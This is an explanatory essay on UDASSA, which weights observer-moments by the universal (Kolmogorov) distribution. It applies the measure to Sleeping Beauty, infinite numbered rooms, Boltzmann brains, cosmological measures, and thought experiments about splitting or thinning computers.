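The programs are 2, 4 or 6 bits long, so they have weights of 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64.

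| Output | Programs that print it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 00, 1000, 110000 | 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 21/64 |
| 0101 | 1001, 110101 | 1/16 + 1/64 = 5/64 |
| 0110 | 110110 | 1/64 |

If you toss a coin for each bit of the program, 0000 comes up 21 times as often as 0110, whereas tossing for each bit of the output would make all sixteen strings equally likely. The shortest program for 0000 accounts for 16/21 of the string's weight. This is why people often approximate m(x) by 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of its shortest program.

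### Dominance

The distribution is called universal because no computable rival can beat it by more than a fixed factor. Let P be any probability distribution over strings that a computer could calculate. Then there is a positive number c, which depends on P but not on the string, such that

m(x) ≥ c × P(x) for every string x.

Suppose k bits are enough to program the universal computer to calculate P and use further random bits to draw a string from it. The first k coin tosses match those bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the machine then prints x with probability P(x). So m(x) is at least 2⁻ᵏ × P(x). Schmidhuber (2002) gives the same inequality for M(x), the version Solomonoff used for prediction, which counts every program whose output starts with x.

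Dominance is most useful for long sequences. If P is the true distribution and k is 100, the universal forecast gives the whole sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that P does, however long it runs. Over a million observations, its extra log loss relative to P averages at most 0.0001 bits per observation. Finney thinks dominance makes the universal distribution a natural choice for weighting information of any kind, and perhaps the only one.

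Dominance stops the universal distribution m from giving a string much less probability than a computable distribution P does, but m can give it much more, so Finney's description of m as within a constant factor of any other distribution isn't quite right. For example, a fair coin gives a thousand zeros in a row a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas a program that prints them may need only a few dozen bits. The bound holds in both directions only between universal distributions built on different machines, because each machine can simulate the other. Even then the factor can be enormous, and Finney noted in 1999 that a contrived machine can give any string a very short program. Someone trying to work out which moment she is living through now can't count on a million further observations to outweigh that factor.

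### From strings to moments

UDASSA combines the universal distribution with the absolute self-selection assumption. To apply it, you first have to turn an observer-moment into a string. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests taking a snapshot of the brain, scanning it and encoding the result in some standard format. If the resulting string is x, the moment has weight m(x). The absolute assumption then treats your present moment as drawn from all observer-moments in proportion to their weights. For two moments x and y that you might be living through,

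credence in x / credence in y = m(x) / m(y).

Finney's own wording is looser: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admits that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3. The number 3 has a very short program, so it gets far more weight than any human experience. Finney responds by considering only objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. Rice mentions that someone who wants the weights only for making decisions could instead leave the number 3 in and have no preferences about it.

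Finney's restriction looks like a reference class, but it causes fewer problems here than the choice of reference class did for SSA. Under SSSA, adding the Prince's wakings to Beauty's class changed her credence in heads. Under UDASSA, adding other members to the class changes neither m(x) nor m(y), so their ratio stays the same. You still need to decide whether thermostats count to work out your chance of being one, but not to compare two human moments.

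UDASSA gives weight to a pattern of information and doesn't require a running process. In *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), Dai imagined one computer running a conscious program while a second merely copied the first one's state after every step. The second computer doubles the weight of the experience if consciousness depends on information, but adds nothing if it depends on computation. Dai leaned towards information because nobody had a formal definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that nobody had a definition of when a physical system contains a given piece of information either. Dai nevertheless wrote that April that he believed a pattern of bits in a single memory chip could be enough for an experience.

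### A world and a locator

Mallah's objection is serious, because with a generous enough reading you can find almost any pattern almost anywhere. A program that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is one of the shortest there are, and it will eventually print every finite string, including the one that encodes your present experience. Finney (1999) explains how this might lead us to conclude that we are probably the product of such a program, and how Dai's approach avoids that conclusion by counting the information it takes to locate a mind in the output as well as the information it takes to create it.

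The definition of m(x) already includes this requirement, because a program contributes to m(x) only if it prints x and then halts. To print your moment and halt, the counting program must specify where to stop. If the moment is a typical string of n bits, the program reaches it after about 2ⁿ numbers, so specifying the stopping point takes about n bits, roughly as many as writing out the moment itself.

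Finney's second example is a brain-sized vat of water in which billions of molecules collide. By choosing which collisions to count, you could find a sequence that matches the firing of his neurons. But a program that picked out those collisions would have to contain something like a full simulation of his brain, so the water contributes almost nothing. On this view, whether the vat is conscious is not a yes-or-no question, because every system contributes to a given experience to some degree.

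Supporters expect most of a human moment's weight to come from programs in two parts. One part generates a world like ours from its laws and starting conditions. The other, the locator (Carlsmith's "claw"), finds a particular brain at a particular time and reads off its state in the standard format. If the world part has w bits and the locator has ℓ, the program contributes

2^−(w + ℓ) = 2^(−w) × 2^(−ℓ).

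The factor 2^(−w) acts as the world's prior, and 2^(−ℓ) is the fraction of that prior that goes to this moment. Unlike SSA and SIA, UDASSA determines both with a single rule, and moments in the same world can get different fractions. If the locators are self-delimiting, the fractions in any one world add up to at most one.

A rough calculation shows why a locator might be short. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, and a brain takes up a little over a litre. About 3 × 10⁸³ brain-sized regions would fit, and 278 bits can pick out one of them. Another 62 bits can pick out a particular tenth of a second since the Big Bang, which makes the locator 340 bits long. Writing out the contents of a brain at one bit per neuron, as in Neal's estimate, would take about 10¹¹ bits. Even if the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the code for reading a brain came to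 a million bits, the two-part program would be about 100,000 times shorter than that. But the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics would make the locator far longer.

A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* thought this approach leads to solipsism. An observer's mental state can be worked out from a world and a pointer to the observer, so it can't be more complex than the two together. The commenter concluded that we should give massive weight to a mental state existing on its own. Christiano replied that the shortest way to describe the state may still be to describe a universe and point into it. The premise is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because a string's complexity is the length of its shortest program, and that program may simulate a universe first. If it does, most of the weight comes from programs that simulate universes. Supporters suspect it does,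 but nobody has proved it, and the same commenter pointed out that there may be other short descriptions, such as a compressed record of the mental state.

Another reader asked whether you should then expect ten heads in a row more often than one time in 1,024, because ten heads is a simpler experience than a jumble of heads and tails. Christiano answered that the effect is slight at most. A program that describes your experience must still describe a lawful universe in which coins usually land at random, and then specify how these ten tosses came out. Specifying any particular jumble takes about ten bits. "All heads" might take slightly fewer, but saving a couple of bits doesn't make the whole experience simple.

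### Why copies add weight

If a world contains two copies of the same brain state, two locators lead to the same string x. Each locator, combined with the world part, forms a complete program for x, and m(x) sums the weights of all such programs. Finney imagines infinitely many universal computers running all possible programs, so that an object's weight is the fraction of computers that print it. An extra copy increases this fraction, even if it differs from the original only in position.

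With N copies and locators of equal length, the total is

N × 2^−(w + ℓ) = 2^−(w + ℓ − log₂N).

So 1,024 copies increase the weight as much as shortening the locator by ten bits would. But there are only 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so copies beyond that number need longer locators and each add less weight.

### Sleeping Beauty with equal locators

For Sleeping Beauty, suppose the program for the heads world and the program for the tails world both have w bits, since each differs from the other only in how a fair coin lands. Suppose also that H1, T1 and T2 each need a locator of ℓ bits, and ignore all longer programs. Then each waking contributes 2^−(w + ℓ), and

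P(heads) = 2^−(w + ℓ) / [3 × 2^−(w + ℓ)] = 1/3.

The exact lengths cancel. This is SIA's answer, and for the same reason: tails has twice as many ways of producing her experience.

Rice notices that the three wakings may all correspond to the same string x, because Beauty can't tell them apart. In that case m(x) is the weight of her experience as a whole and doesn't directly give the probability of heads. The calculation above avoids this problem by finding what share of m(x) comes from programs that contain a heads world. Rice suggests storing a number in a part of Beauty's brain that she can't consciously access. The three strings then differ, but she still can't use the difference to tell which waking this is.

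Rice also shows how much depends on the lengths being equal. Suppose the program uses one bit to choose between heads and tails, and on tails needs a further bit to choose between the two wakings. The tails wakings then have half the weight of the heads waking, and the answer is 1/2. In general, if the tails locators are d bits longer,

P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 2 × 2^(−d)).

This gives 1/3 when d = 0, 1/2 when d = 1 and 2/3 when d = 2.

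If locators work like dates, "Monday" should take as many bits in the heads world as in the tails world, and "Tuesday" should take about the same number. The probability of heads will then be close to 1/3. But if a locator can specify "the only waking", it may be shorter in the heads world. A commenter on Christiano's post wondered whether locators could use such shortcuts. The definition of UDASSA doesn't rule them out.

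### From the everything-list to LessWrong

Dai's interest in the subject grew out of a discussion on a mailing list for extropians, a group of technological optimists. In January 1998 another member pointed him to Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, which treats universes as the outputs of programs. Dai noted its similarity to a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed that all mathematical structures exist, although neither author cited the other. The same day he set up a new mailing list, the everything-list, to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his announcement he suggested both papers as starting points, along with Bostrom's work on the Doomsday argument, and asked what a reasonable probability distribution would be for "the universe that I am in".

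If every possible universe exists, every possible experience happens somewhere, so asking whether an experience occurs is no use. In a January 1999 exchange, one member said that the number of times a conscious program runs makes no difference, as long as it runs at all. Dai replied that if everything exists, all experiences would then have the same measure, which is possible only if there are finitely many of them. He needed a measure that could vary between experiences, and program length provided one.

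At first Dai didn't think the measure could predict anything. He compared it to the odds of being dealt a particular hand of cards. Once you have looked at your hand, the odds no longer help you play, but they help explain why you hold those cards. Likewise, a larger measure might explain why Finney was Finney and not an alien. Dai added that the premise of being a random selection can't lead to new conclusions, because your knowledge of who you are supersedes it. That seems too strong, because Sleeping Beauty knows who she is but not which waking this is, and the weights still affect how she should divide her credence. Finney did want predictions, and his summary says that we should expect outcomes with higher measure.

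The summary began as a post to the list in July 2005, after another member had asked for people's favourite theories of why everything exists. Christiano appears to have arrived at the same idea independently in April 2011, in his post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai commented that this had been his main approach until he gave it up for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance instead of updating on its location. Christiano then edited the post to say that the idea was exactly the same as Dai's, and used the name UDASSA in a second post nine days after the first.

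### What "absolute" means

Finney and Christiano use the same formula but explain the absolute assumption differently. Finney tells you to think of your present moment as randomly selected from all the moments in the universe. Taken literally, this is SSSA with every observer-moment in the reference class, which would give them all equal weight. Finney gets unequal weights only because he combines it with the universal distribution, which he considers the important part. He says the choice between the absolute assumption and related assumptions isn't fundamental.

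Christiano applies the complexity prior directly to experiences. The usual procedure is to choose a universe by its complexity and then use some other rule to choose an observer within it. When a commenter described his approach as a prior over centred worlds, Christiano disagreed and said it was a prior over subjective states. He said the approach was "defined by" solipsism, though of an empty sort, since other people's states are probably just as easy to describe as one's own.

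This disagreement doesn't change the arithmetic, because both of them count every program that outputs the moment. Rice thinks the name "UDASSA" is wrong on either account and would prefer one that linked it to self-indication, because extra copies make a world more credible under UDASSA, as they do under SIA.

Finney and Christiano also make claims about what exists. Finney assumes that only information objects exist, and counts universes, observers and integers among them. Christiano suspects that the mathematical possibility of his thoughts is enough for him to be conscious. But someone who believes in a single physical universe can use the same method. She can treat each program as a hypothesis about how her present experience arises. Her prior credence that a certain world is the actual one is then 2^(−w), and her credence, given that world, that she is at a certain place in it is 2^(−ℓ).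 On this reading, the counting program is an improbable hypothesis, and she doesn't have to believe that anyone lives in its output.

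## What does the universal measure say about infinite worlds and Boltzmann brains?

Suppose God creates identical people in identical rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the numbers on the outsides of the doors so that nobody can see their own. If there are infinitely many rooms, equal weights don't give a probability of being in any particular room, but weights based on program length do. This example is simple enough to calculate those weights exactly.

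### A row of numbered rooms

Assume that everyone's locator is the same except for the part that states the room number. Plain binary numerals won't work for that part, because locators have to be self-delimiting and 1 is the beginning of 10. One solution is to put zeros in front of the numeral, one fewer than it has digits. Room 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 00101. A machine that reads two zeros knows that a three-digit numeral follows. The code for room n therefore has

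2 × floor(log₂ n) + 1 bits,

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. As before, each extra bit halves the weight.

| Rooms | Bits in the code | Weight of each room | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Each group has twice as many rooms as the one before, but each room has a quarter of the weight of a room in the previous group, so the group's total halves. The totals 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. If the row is infinite, your credence should be 1/2 that you are in Room 1 and 1/32 that you are in Room 5.

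Now let God toss a fair coin, making a million rooms on heads and infinitely many on tails. All the rooms above one million share about 1.04 millionths of the weight. If the two world programs are equally long,

P(tails) = 1 / (1 + 0.99999896) ≈ 0.50000026.

Under SIA, you would be certain of tails but have no way to divide that probability among the rooms. The infinitely many extra people hardly affect the result under the universal measure.

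The figure depends on the code. A more efficient code replaces the string of zeros with a shorter way of stating how many digits follow. The rooms above one million then share about 5 per cent of the weight, and the credence in tails rises to about 0.51. The world programs may also differ in length. A program that stops after exactly a million rooms has to contain that number, so the infinite world could easily be the simpler one.

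The code also allows comparisons between infinite worlds. Suppose God tosses a coin and fills only the odd-numbered rooms if it lands heads, and only the even-numbered rooms if it lands tails. The odd rooms have a total weight of 3/4 and the even rooms 1/4, so your credence in heads should be 3/4. SIA gives no answer here. But it is hard to see why heads should be more likely, since the people in the even rooms are arranged exactly like those in the odd rooms, moved along by one room.

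The same code limits what the Presumptuous Philosopher can infer from the number of observers. Put ten observers in numbered rooms on theory B and ten trillion on theory A. The first ten rooms already have a weight of

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 3/128 = 115/128,

or about 0.9, and the other trillions can add only the remaining 0.1. She now favours A by about 1.1 to 1, where SIA had her favour it by a trillion to one. If the physicists' experiment then gives a result a million times as probable on B, she favours B by about 900,000 to 1. Even if B had only Room 1, no number of extra rooms could do more than double A's weight relative to B's.

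### Brains that form by chance

The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann imagined a fixed set of particles interacting forever. Dorr and Arntzenius explain that such particles eventually come arbitrarily close to every arrangement their energy allows, including arrangements that contain observers. Most of these observers are what physicists call Boltzmann brains, isolated and short-lived products of small random fluctuations. Some modern theories predict that Boltzmann brains will keep forming long after the stars have burned out, though this depends partly on how one interprets quantum theory.

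Boltzmann brains raise two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is that almost all of them have chaotic experiences, so a theory that predicts enough of them implies that orderly experience like ours is very rare. The second is that a few of them, by chance, have exactly your present experience, including false memories. If there are enough of those, you may have to conclude that you are probably one.

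Dorr and Arntzenius address the problem of rarity with a rule they call Proportion, which applies to worlds with finitely many observers. Under this rule, your prior credence that you have some property, given a hypothesis about the world, should equal the share of all observer-time that you would expect observers to spend with that property if the hypothesis were true. They compare two similar theories. Brains predicts an enormous but finite number of Boltzmann brains, while No Brains includes some mechanism that prevents them. Your evidence is that you are sitting in a comfortable room with a cup of tea.

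Suppose, for example, that experiences like yours take up a thousandth of observer-time on No Brains. If the brains' lives total a billion times as much time as ordinary lives, the share on Brains is about 10⁻¹². The cup of tea then favours No Brains by about a billion to one. Brains could still come out ahead if the mechanism in No Brains were so contrived that the theory deserved a tiny prior. But the more brains there are, the smaller that prior would have to be, and the harder it would be to defend.

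The universal measure gives a different result. Only programs that print your own observer-moment add to its weight, so the chaotic brains contribute nothing. If your ordinary self has a locator of the same length in both worlds, the cup of tea is hardly evidence for one over the other. Ordinary experiments still work if the experimenters have the same locators under both theories.

That leaves the brains that match you exactly. Supporters of the universal measure expect these to need very long locators. Suppose that each brain-sized region of the far future has a probability of 2^(−b) of containing your exact state by chance. The coordinates of all the regions have a total weight of at most one within that world. On average, then, the matching regions have a total weight of at most

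1 × 2^(−b) = 2^(−b).

This holds whether there are 10⁹⁰ regions or infinitely many, because adding regions makes most coordinates longer. If a brain's state takes 10¹¹ bits to write out, as Neal estimates, b is about 10¹¹. A locator for an ordinary brain in the observable universe may need only a few hundred bits.

Carlsmith reports this hope without fully endorsing it, and compares the world to a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal beside a library of every possible book of a certain length. The library also contains *Hamlet*, but "the book on the pedestal" is a far shorter instruction than the directions to the right shelf.

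### Müller's two locators

The argument from coordinates leaves out locators that search for a brain by what it contains. Müller (2019) considers these in *Law without law*. In his theory, an observer's present state determines the probabilities of the next one through a version of the universal distribution. He imagines a universe with one ordinary person, Bob, on a planet, and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains in exactly Bob's state. Bob's next experience will be ordinary, while the brains' will be very strange. If each copy counted equally, anyone in that state should expect the strange experience with odds of 10⁹⁰ to 1.

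Müller identifies an observer with a state rather than a physical object, so he thinks it is meaningless to ask which copy Bob is. The meaningful question is which state comes next. A Boltzmann brain whose next state also matched ordinary Bob's would not change the answer, so only the brains that are about to diverge from him matter.

He then considers two ways for a program to find such a brain. It could scan the universe in a simple pseudo-random order and follow any observers it finds. This program is short, but the chance that it ever prints Bob's exact state is tiny. Or it could search specifically for Bob's state. This program is sure to find a match, but it must contain a description of that state, which makes it at least as long as the shortest description of Bob. He concludes that in both cases the program that follows Bob on the planet dominates, and that the number of brains is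 irrelevant.

His reasoning about the second program is less secure, and it rests on a principle that he supports with intuition and calls a reasonable conjecture. The shortest description of Bob may itself be a program that simulates the universe and locates him on the planet. A slightly longer program could continue the simulation until a chance duplicate appeared and follow the duplicate instead, with only the search needing extra instructions. If those instructions took 100 bits, the brains would have about 10⁻³⁰ of ordinary Bob's weight, which is still negligible but far more than 2^(−b) with b at 10¹¹. So the brains' disadvantage may come mainly from the length of the search routine, and nobody has worked out how long that would be.

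Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, argues that the length of the shortest program for a physical state is the most fundamental measure of its entropy, or disorder. In a deterministic world this length grows extremely slowly, since you can compute any later state from the starting state, the law and the number of steps. This helps to explain why a program that finds a chance-formed brain needs many bits. Most of them specify when to stop, as in the program that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

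Ebtekar also proves, for the simplified universes he models, that a system cut off from its surroundings can't gain information about past events. By this standard, a brain that forms by chance in empty space has no information about the life it seems to remember, even if every detail of the memory happens to be correct.

Ebtekar and Müller both treat program length as a kind of entropy, but they explain the orderly past from different starting points. Ebtekar starts with a physical world in which observers are physical systems and the laws are the same forwards and backwards in time. He argues that only a special initial condition can make the past differ from the future. Müller starts with observer states and derives the appearance of a world from them. He predicts that observers will find a simple, low-entropy beginning, because simple computations typically start in a simple state and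 become more complex as they run. On his view, the early universe need not have been a chance fluctuation out of something older.

Müller concludes that nobody can rule out a theory of the universe on the grounds that we aren't Boltzmann brains, though many cosmologists would resist this. The universal measure supports him to the extent that it makes orderly experience nearly neutral between Brains and No Brains. Dorr and Arntzenius think such experience can be very strong evidence against Brains, because Proportion divides by the total amount of observer-time, so each chaotic brain lowers the probability of experiencing a comfortable room. Anyone who thinks a theory should lose credibility for making nearly all experience chaotic has a reason to prefer Proportion. However, Proportion applies only when there are finitely many observers, and many cosmological theories predict infinitely many.

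### Measures for an infinite cosmos

Dorr and Arntzenius extend their approach to infinite worlds with the example of an endless plain of black and white houses, arranged like a chessboard with one person born in each. They say your credence that your house is black should be 1/2, because if you draw a circle around any point, the share of observer-time inside it that people spend in black houses approaches 1/2 as the circle grows.

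Listing the houses in a different order can give a different share, as it did with the bearded observers, but such a list would have to jump around the plain in ever larger leaps. Dorr and Arntzenius prefer the circles because they are simpler. This requires them to give up the principle that shuffling the observers, so that each takes exactly one other's place, should never affect your credences. For the chessboard, that principle would require your credence to be not only 1/2 but also 1/3, 1/4 and every other fraction between 0 and 1. They would rather give up the principle than be certain that the world is finite.

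Sometimes several simple methods disagree. In another of Dorr and Arntzenius's examples, a wall crosses an infinite road. The houses are 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting the houses inside growing circles gives a credence of 100/101 that you live in the west. Counting outwards from the wall, adding the same number of houses on each side, gives 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius suggest taking a weighted average of the simple methods, with more weight for the simpler ones. Equal weights would give about 0.75 in this example.

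The universal distribution averages in much the same way. If a method for drawing an observer at random takes k bits to program, the distribution gives that method a weight of about 2^(−k). It can't include the growing circles exactly, since no program can draw evenly from infinitely many houses, but it can include an even draw from one very large circle. Dorr and Arntzenius don't tie simplicity to program length, and they doubt that there is one correct way to measure it. They also think simplicity can't be the only test, because a very simple method might count rocks as observers.

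Cosmologists face a harder version of this problem with inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In typical models, pockets of ordinary space keep forming, infinitely many of them suitable for life, while inflation continues forever in the space between them. Counting observers within growing spheres doesn't help, because the closest equivalents of those spheres in relativistic spacetime can each contain infinitely many observers. Physicists have therefore proposed cosmological measures, rules for defining what share of the observers in such a universe have a given property.

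The proper-time measure counts the observers that arise from a patch of space within a fixed time, then lets that time increase. New pockets form so quickly that, whenever you stop counting, nearly all the observers are in the youngest pockets. This implies, absurdly, that almost everyone lives much sooner after their local Big Bang than we do and measures a microwave background hotter than 2.7 kelvin. Most observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance in the early heat and soon die from it.

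Other proposals avoid this by limiting the count differently. The scale-factor measure stops counting when space has expanded by a given amount. The causal-diamond measure follows a single path through spacetime and counts only what lies in both the future of an early point on the path and the past of a late one. Another approach assigns shares within each kind of pocket and then combines the kinds. In some versions, Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers, because a finite starting region of a pocket like ours produces finitely many ordinary observers and then, as it empties and cools, endlessly many brains.

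Dorr and Arntzenius disagree with physicists who regard this variety of measures as a crisis, or as a reason to abandon inflation. Suppose two simple measures start with equal weight, and one gives our evidence a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ while the other gives it 10⁻³. Once you condition on the evidence, the first measure keeps only about 10⁻⁴⁷ of the weight, and you can ignore it. Inflation would be in trouble only if every simple measure made our evidence extremely improbable, and nobody has shown that. They add that there needn't be a fact about which measure is objectively correct. A Boltzmann baby has different evidence from ours and could reasonably favour a different measure for the same universe.

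The universal distribution is not the only way to let observations count as evidence in an infinite universe, but it avoids a separate search for a stopping rule because its weights always have a finite sum. Anyone who adopts it for this reason also has to accept how it treats people with identical experiences.

### Unequal weight for identical people

In the row of numbered rooms, Room 1 has a weight of 1/2 and Room 10 has a weight of 1/128. By these weights, you are 64 times as likely to be in Room 1 as in Room 10, although the people in the two rooms are exactly alike. Room 1 has about 275 billion times the weight of Room 1,000,000.

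Carlsmith jokingly calls this "soul magnetism", as if God threw a soul into the world and the people with short locators pulled harder on it. The objection is that all these people are equally real and physically the same, so nothing about them explains why you should expect so strongly to be one rather than another. Having a short binary numeral on your door doesn't seem to be the right kind of reason, and neither does standing next to an unusually large sign, which might also shorten your locator.

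He tests the idea with a bet. God wakes you once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and you care only about the waking you are now in. Someone offers you $30 if you are in Room 1, on condition that you pay $70 if you are in Room 2. Carlsmith uses a slightly different code, on which Room 1 has three times the weight of Room 2. Your credence in Room 1 is then 3/4, and the bet is worth

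3/4 × $30 − 1/4 × $70 = $5.

The bet is worth accepting. (With the code in the table, the credence is 4/5 and the expected gain is $10.) But Carlsmith doesn't believe he would come out ahead, because he doesn't expect to walk out and find that he was in Room 1 three times out of four. The same reasoning leads to accepting at both wakings, for a combined loss of $40 each time God repeats the experiment.

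As Carlsmith recognises, the combined loss isn't decisive, because at each waking you care only about that waking. A defender can also say that counting the two wakings equally assumes what is in dispute. But the credence is suspicious even without a count, because it depends on the numbers painted on doors that you can't see, which shouldn't affect where you expect to be. If God had painted 2 and 3 on the doors instead of 1 and 2, the codes in the table would be equally long and your credence would be 1/2.

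The best reply on behalf of the universal measure is that infinite worlds make unequal weights unavoidable, because equal weights can't add up to one. Carlsmith accepts that we may need something like soul magnetism to give each of infinitely many people a well-behaved probability. The reply depends on the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, which Dorr and Arntzenius don't require. Without that rule, every house on their chessboard can have probability zero, but you then need another rule for how likely you are to be in a particular house if you learn that you are in one of two.

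Carlsmith argues that even if the reply is right about infinite rows, it doesn't justify large differences in weight between a few people in a finite row. The weights in an endless row must eventually shrink, but they needn't shrink by a factor of three or four between the first room and the second. He also rejects the compromise of using equal weights for finite rows and unequal weights for infinite ones. You would have to know whether the row ever ended before you could compare Room 1 with Room 2, which he finds objectionably ad hoc.

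A defender might want weights that stay nearly equal for as many people as we are ever likely to consider and only then fall, but such weights bring back the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. For example, 0 followed by 44 binary digits could stand for one of the first 17 trillion or so rooms, and 1 followed by the earlier kind of code could stand for any later room. The first 17 trillion or so rooms would then have equal weight. Ten trillion of them would have a trillion times the weight of ten, so she would again favour theory A by a trillion to one. Carlsmith points out the general tension that the more nearly equal the weights are, the less they limit her confidence.

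A defender also cannot simply choose the level code. The universal distribution adds up the weights of all programs, including the short one for Room 1, so the weights of the numbered rooms remain very uneven. The weights may be more even for people whose locators are positions in space, since the coordinates of two neighbours take about the same number of bits. But coordinates of 340 bits, as in the earlier estimate for a brain in the observable universe, allow about 10¹⁰² equally weighted observers before the weights have to fall. Up to that number, the philosopher could be as presumptuous as she was under SIA.

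## What does the universal measure say about copies, split computers and quantum branches?

A second copy of a brain adds weight to the experience the two share, and Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* says that even exact copies count. But a physical system can change from one copy into two by small steps, so it is hard to say when the second copy appears. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one, then works through a case of this gradual change. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification.

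Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. According to Unification, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this implausible, especially if the universe is infinite. Every possible brain state then exists somewhere whatever we do, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain. Unification also brings back the problem of the microwave background. Exactly one experience of each possible kind would exist, and presumably there are as many kinds of reading 3.1 kelvin as of reading 2.7, so neither reading would be more common, whatever the true temperature.

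The universal measure avoids both results without counting experiences. Copying a brain in pain gives that pain more weight, even if the same pain already exists elsewhere. Readings of 2.7 can also have far more weight than readings of 3.1.

### One computer becomes two

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines one made of copper wire that simulates a mind and the virtual world it lives in, and he turns it into two computers in four steps:

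1. The computer runs normally, with signals passing along each wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the middle of each wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone puts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

The memory and the logic gates go through the same steps. There is one mind at the start and, given Duplication, there are two at the end. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the last step only separates halves that already work independently, so Bostrom concludes that one mind becomes two at step 3. Until then, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half, whereas after step 3 each half would continue its own computation even if the two received different inputs.

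But step 3 can also happen gradually. One way is to insulate the computer one component at a time. Doubling a single logic gate doesn't create a second experience, because a gate is far too simple to have one. Bostrom thinks a second stream of experience begins when a separate stretch of circuit is large enough, and stays separate long enough, to produce experience on its own. The other way is to start with an insulating sheet too thin to stop any current and slowly thicken it everywhere. He models the leaky sheet as a device that lets each signal through with probability P, which falls from 1 to 0 as the sheet thickens. It is hard to see why a second mind would appear at any particular value of P. He concludes that a system with unreliable or partly parallel components can have a fractional number of experiences.

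### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano considers a computer two atoms thick that is running a simulation of you. It can be split into two layers, each of which keeps running the same simulation. Unless the thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones together, splitting it matters morally, and we have to say when the change happens. That is hard to do if the layers could already run independently before they were separated. It is also unclear what to say about two separate computers that occasionally compare their states and destroy themselves if they differ, since each comparison might turn two minds back into one. Christiano thinks these difficulties are worse than accepting that the thick computer counts twice as much as a thin one.

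The universal measure gives him this result if locators pick out layers of atoms. Both layers carry the same signals, so a program can read the whole state of the mind from either one. If the world part of the program has w bits and the locator for a layer has ℓ bits, the weight before the split is

2 × 2^−(w + ℓ).

After the split, one locator of the same length points to each half, so the total is the same. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* instead describes the split as doubling the number of copies while making each one harder to specify. In this description, the thick computer is one object with a locator of ℓ − 1 bits, and the split replaces it with two objects that each have a locator of ℓ bits, so the total is still the same.

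None of Bostrom's four steps would then change the weight. The insulation affects what would happen if the two halves received different signals, but the locator reads only the signals that actually occur. Christiano has to give up substrate independence, the principle that a simulation counts the same whatever hardware runs it. He welcomes this, because his earlier views about simulations turned out to be inconsistent.

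### Would you rather be thinner or risk being shut down?

Dai asked him to imagine living in a simulation on a computer two atoms thick. The simulation's keeper offers a choice. She can move you to a computer one atom thick, or she can toss a coin and shut you down if it lands tails. If each layer has weight u, the expected weights are

- moving: u
- tossing the coin: 1/2 × 2u + 1/2 × 0 = u.

Dai wondered whether anyone would really be indifferent. Christiano had already accepted a very similar trade in the comments on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, where he wrote that having two copies with probability 1/2 is no different from having one copy for certain. But you wouldn't notice the move, whereas the coin has an even chance of ending your life. The comparison is more extreme with a thicker computer. Moving from one a million atoms thick to one a single atom thick would be as bad as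 a 999,999 in a million chance of being shut down.

Another commenter objected that two locators that differ only in which layer they name should count for less than two that pick out different people. This commenter thought most of us would prefer a world with many different people to a world with one person on a very thick and inefficient computer. The universal distribution can't discount similar locators in this way, because it adds up the weights of all the programs, however similar they are.

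Carlsmith doubts the argument that led to this position. Christiano objects that ignoring thickness makes something important vague, but philosophers have learned to live with vagueness about many important things. A fractional number of experiences would also be easier to accept than Christiano's view. The number could rise gradually from one to two as the insulation improved, and thinning a computer would make no difference. Splitting a computer would then increase the amount of experience, but anyone who objects to copying a brain in pain already believes that copying can do this. The computers that destroy themselves remain a hard case. They can compute different things only until the next comparison, so the number of experiences might depend on how often they compare.

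### Locators that follow a computer

The calculation above treats a locator as a fixed address in space and time. In reply to Christiano, one commenter proposed that a locator could instead specify where the computer was at some earlier time and how to track it from then on.

In the commenter's example, a computer two atoms thick loses a layer if a coin lands heads. With fixed addresses, the mind it runs has weight u after heads and 2u after tails, so it should expect tails with probability 2u / (u + 2u) = 2/3, even though the coin is fair. A simulated gambler could therefore raise the probability she should assign to winning by arranging for her computer to be thinned whenever she loses.

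With a tracking locator of t bits, the program simply follows whatever is left of the computer. The loss of a layer adds almost nothing to its length, so the probability of tails is close to 1/2. If the computer splits into two working halves, the program needs one more bit to say which half to follow, and the total is

2 × 2^−(t + 1) = 2^−t.

Splitting still leaves the total weight unchanged, as Christiano wanted, and thinning now removes almost none of it. In Dai's choice, moving to the thin computer keeps nearly all of your weight, while the coin toss halves your expected weight. In the table, v is the original weight of the thick computer under tracking.

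| State of the computer | Weight with fixed addresses | Weight with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Two atoms thick | 2u | v |
| One layer scraped off | u | v |
| Split, both halves together | 2u | v |
| Split, one half alone | u | v/2 |

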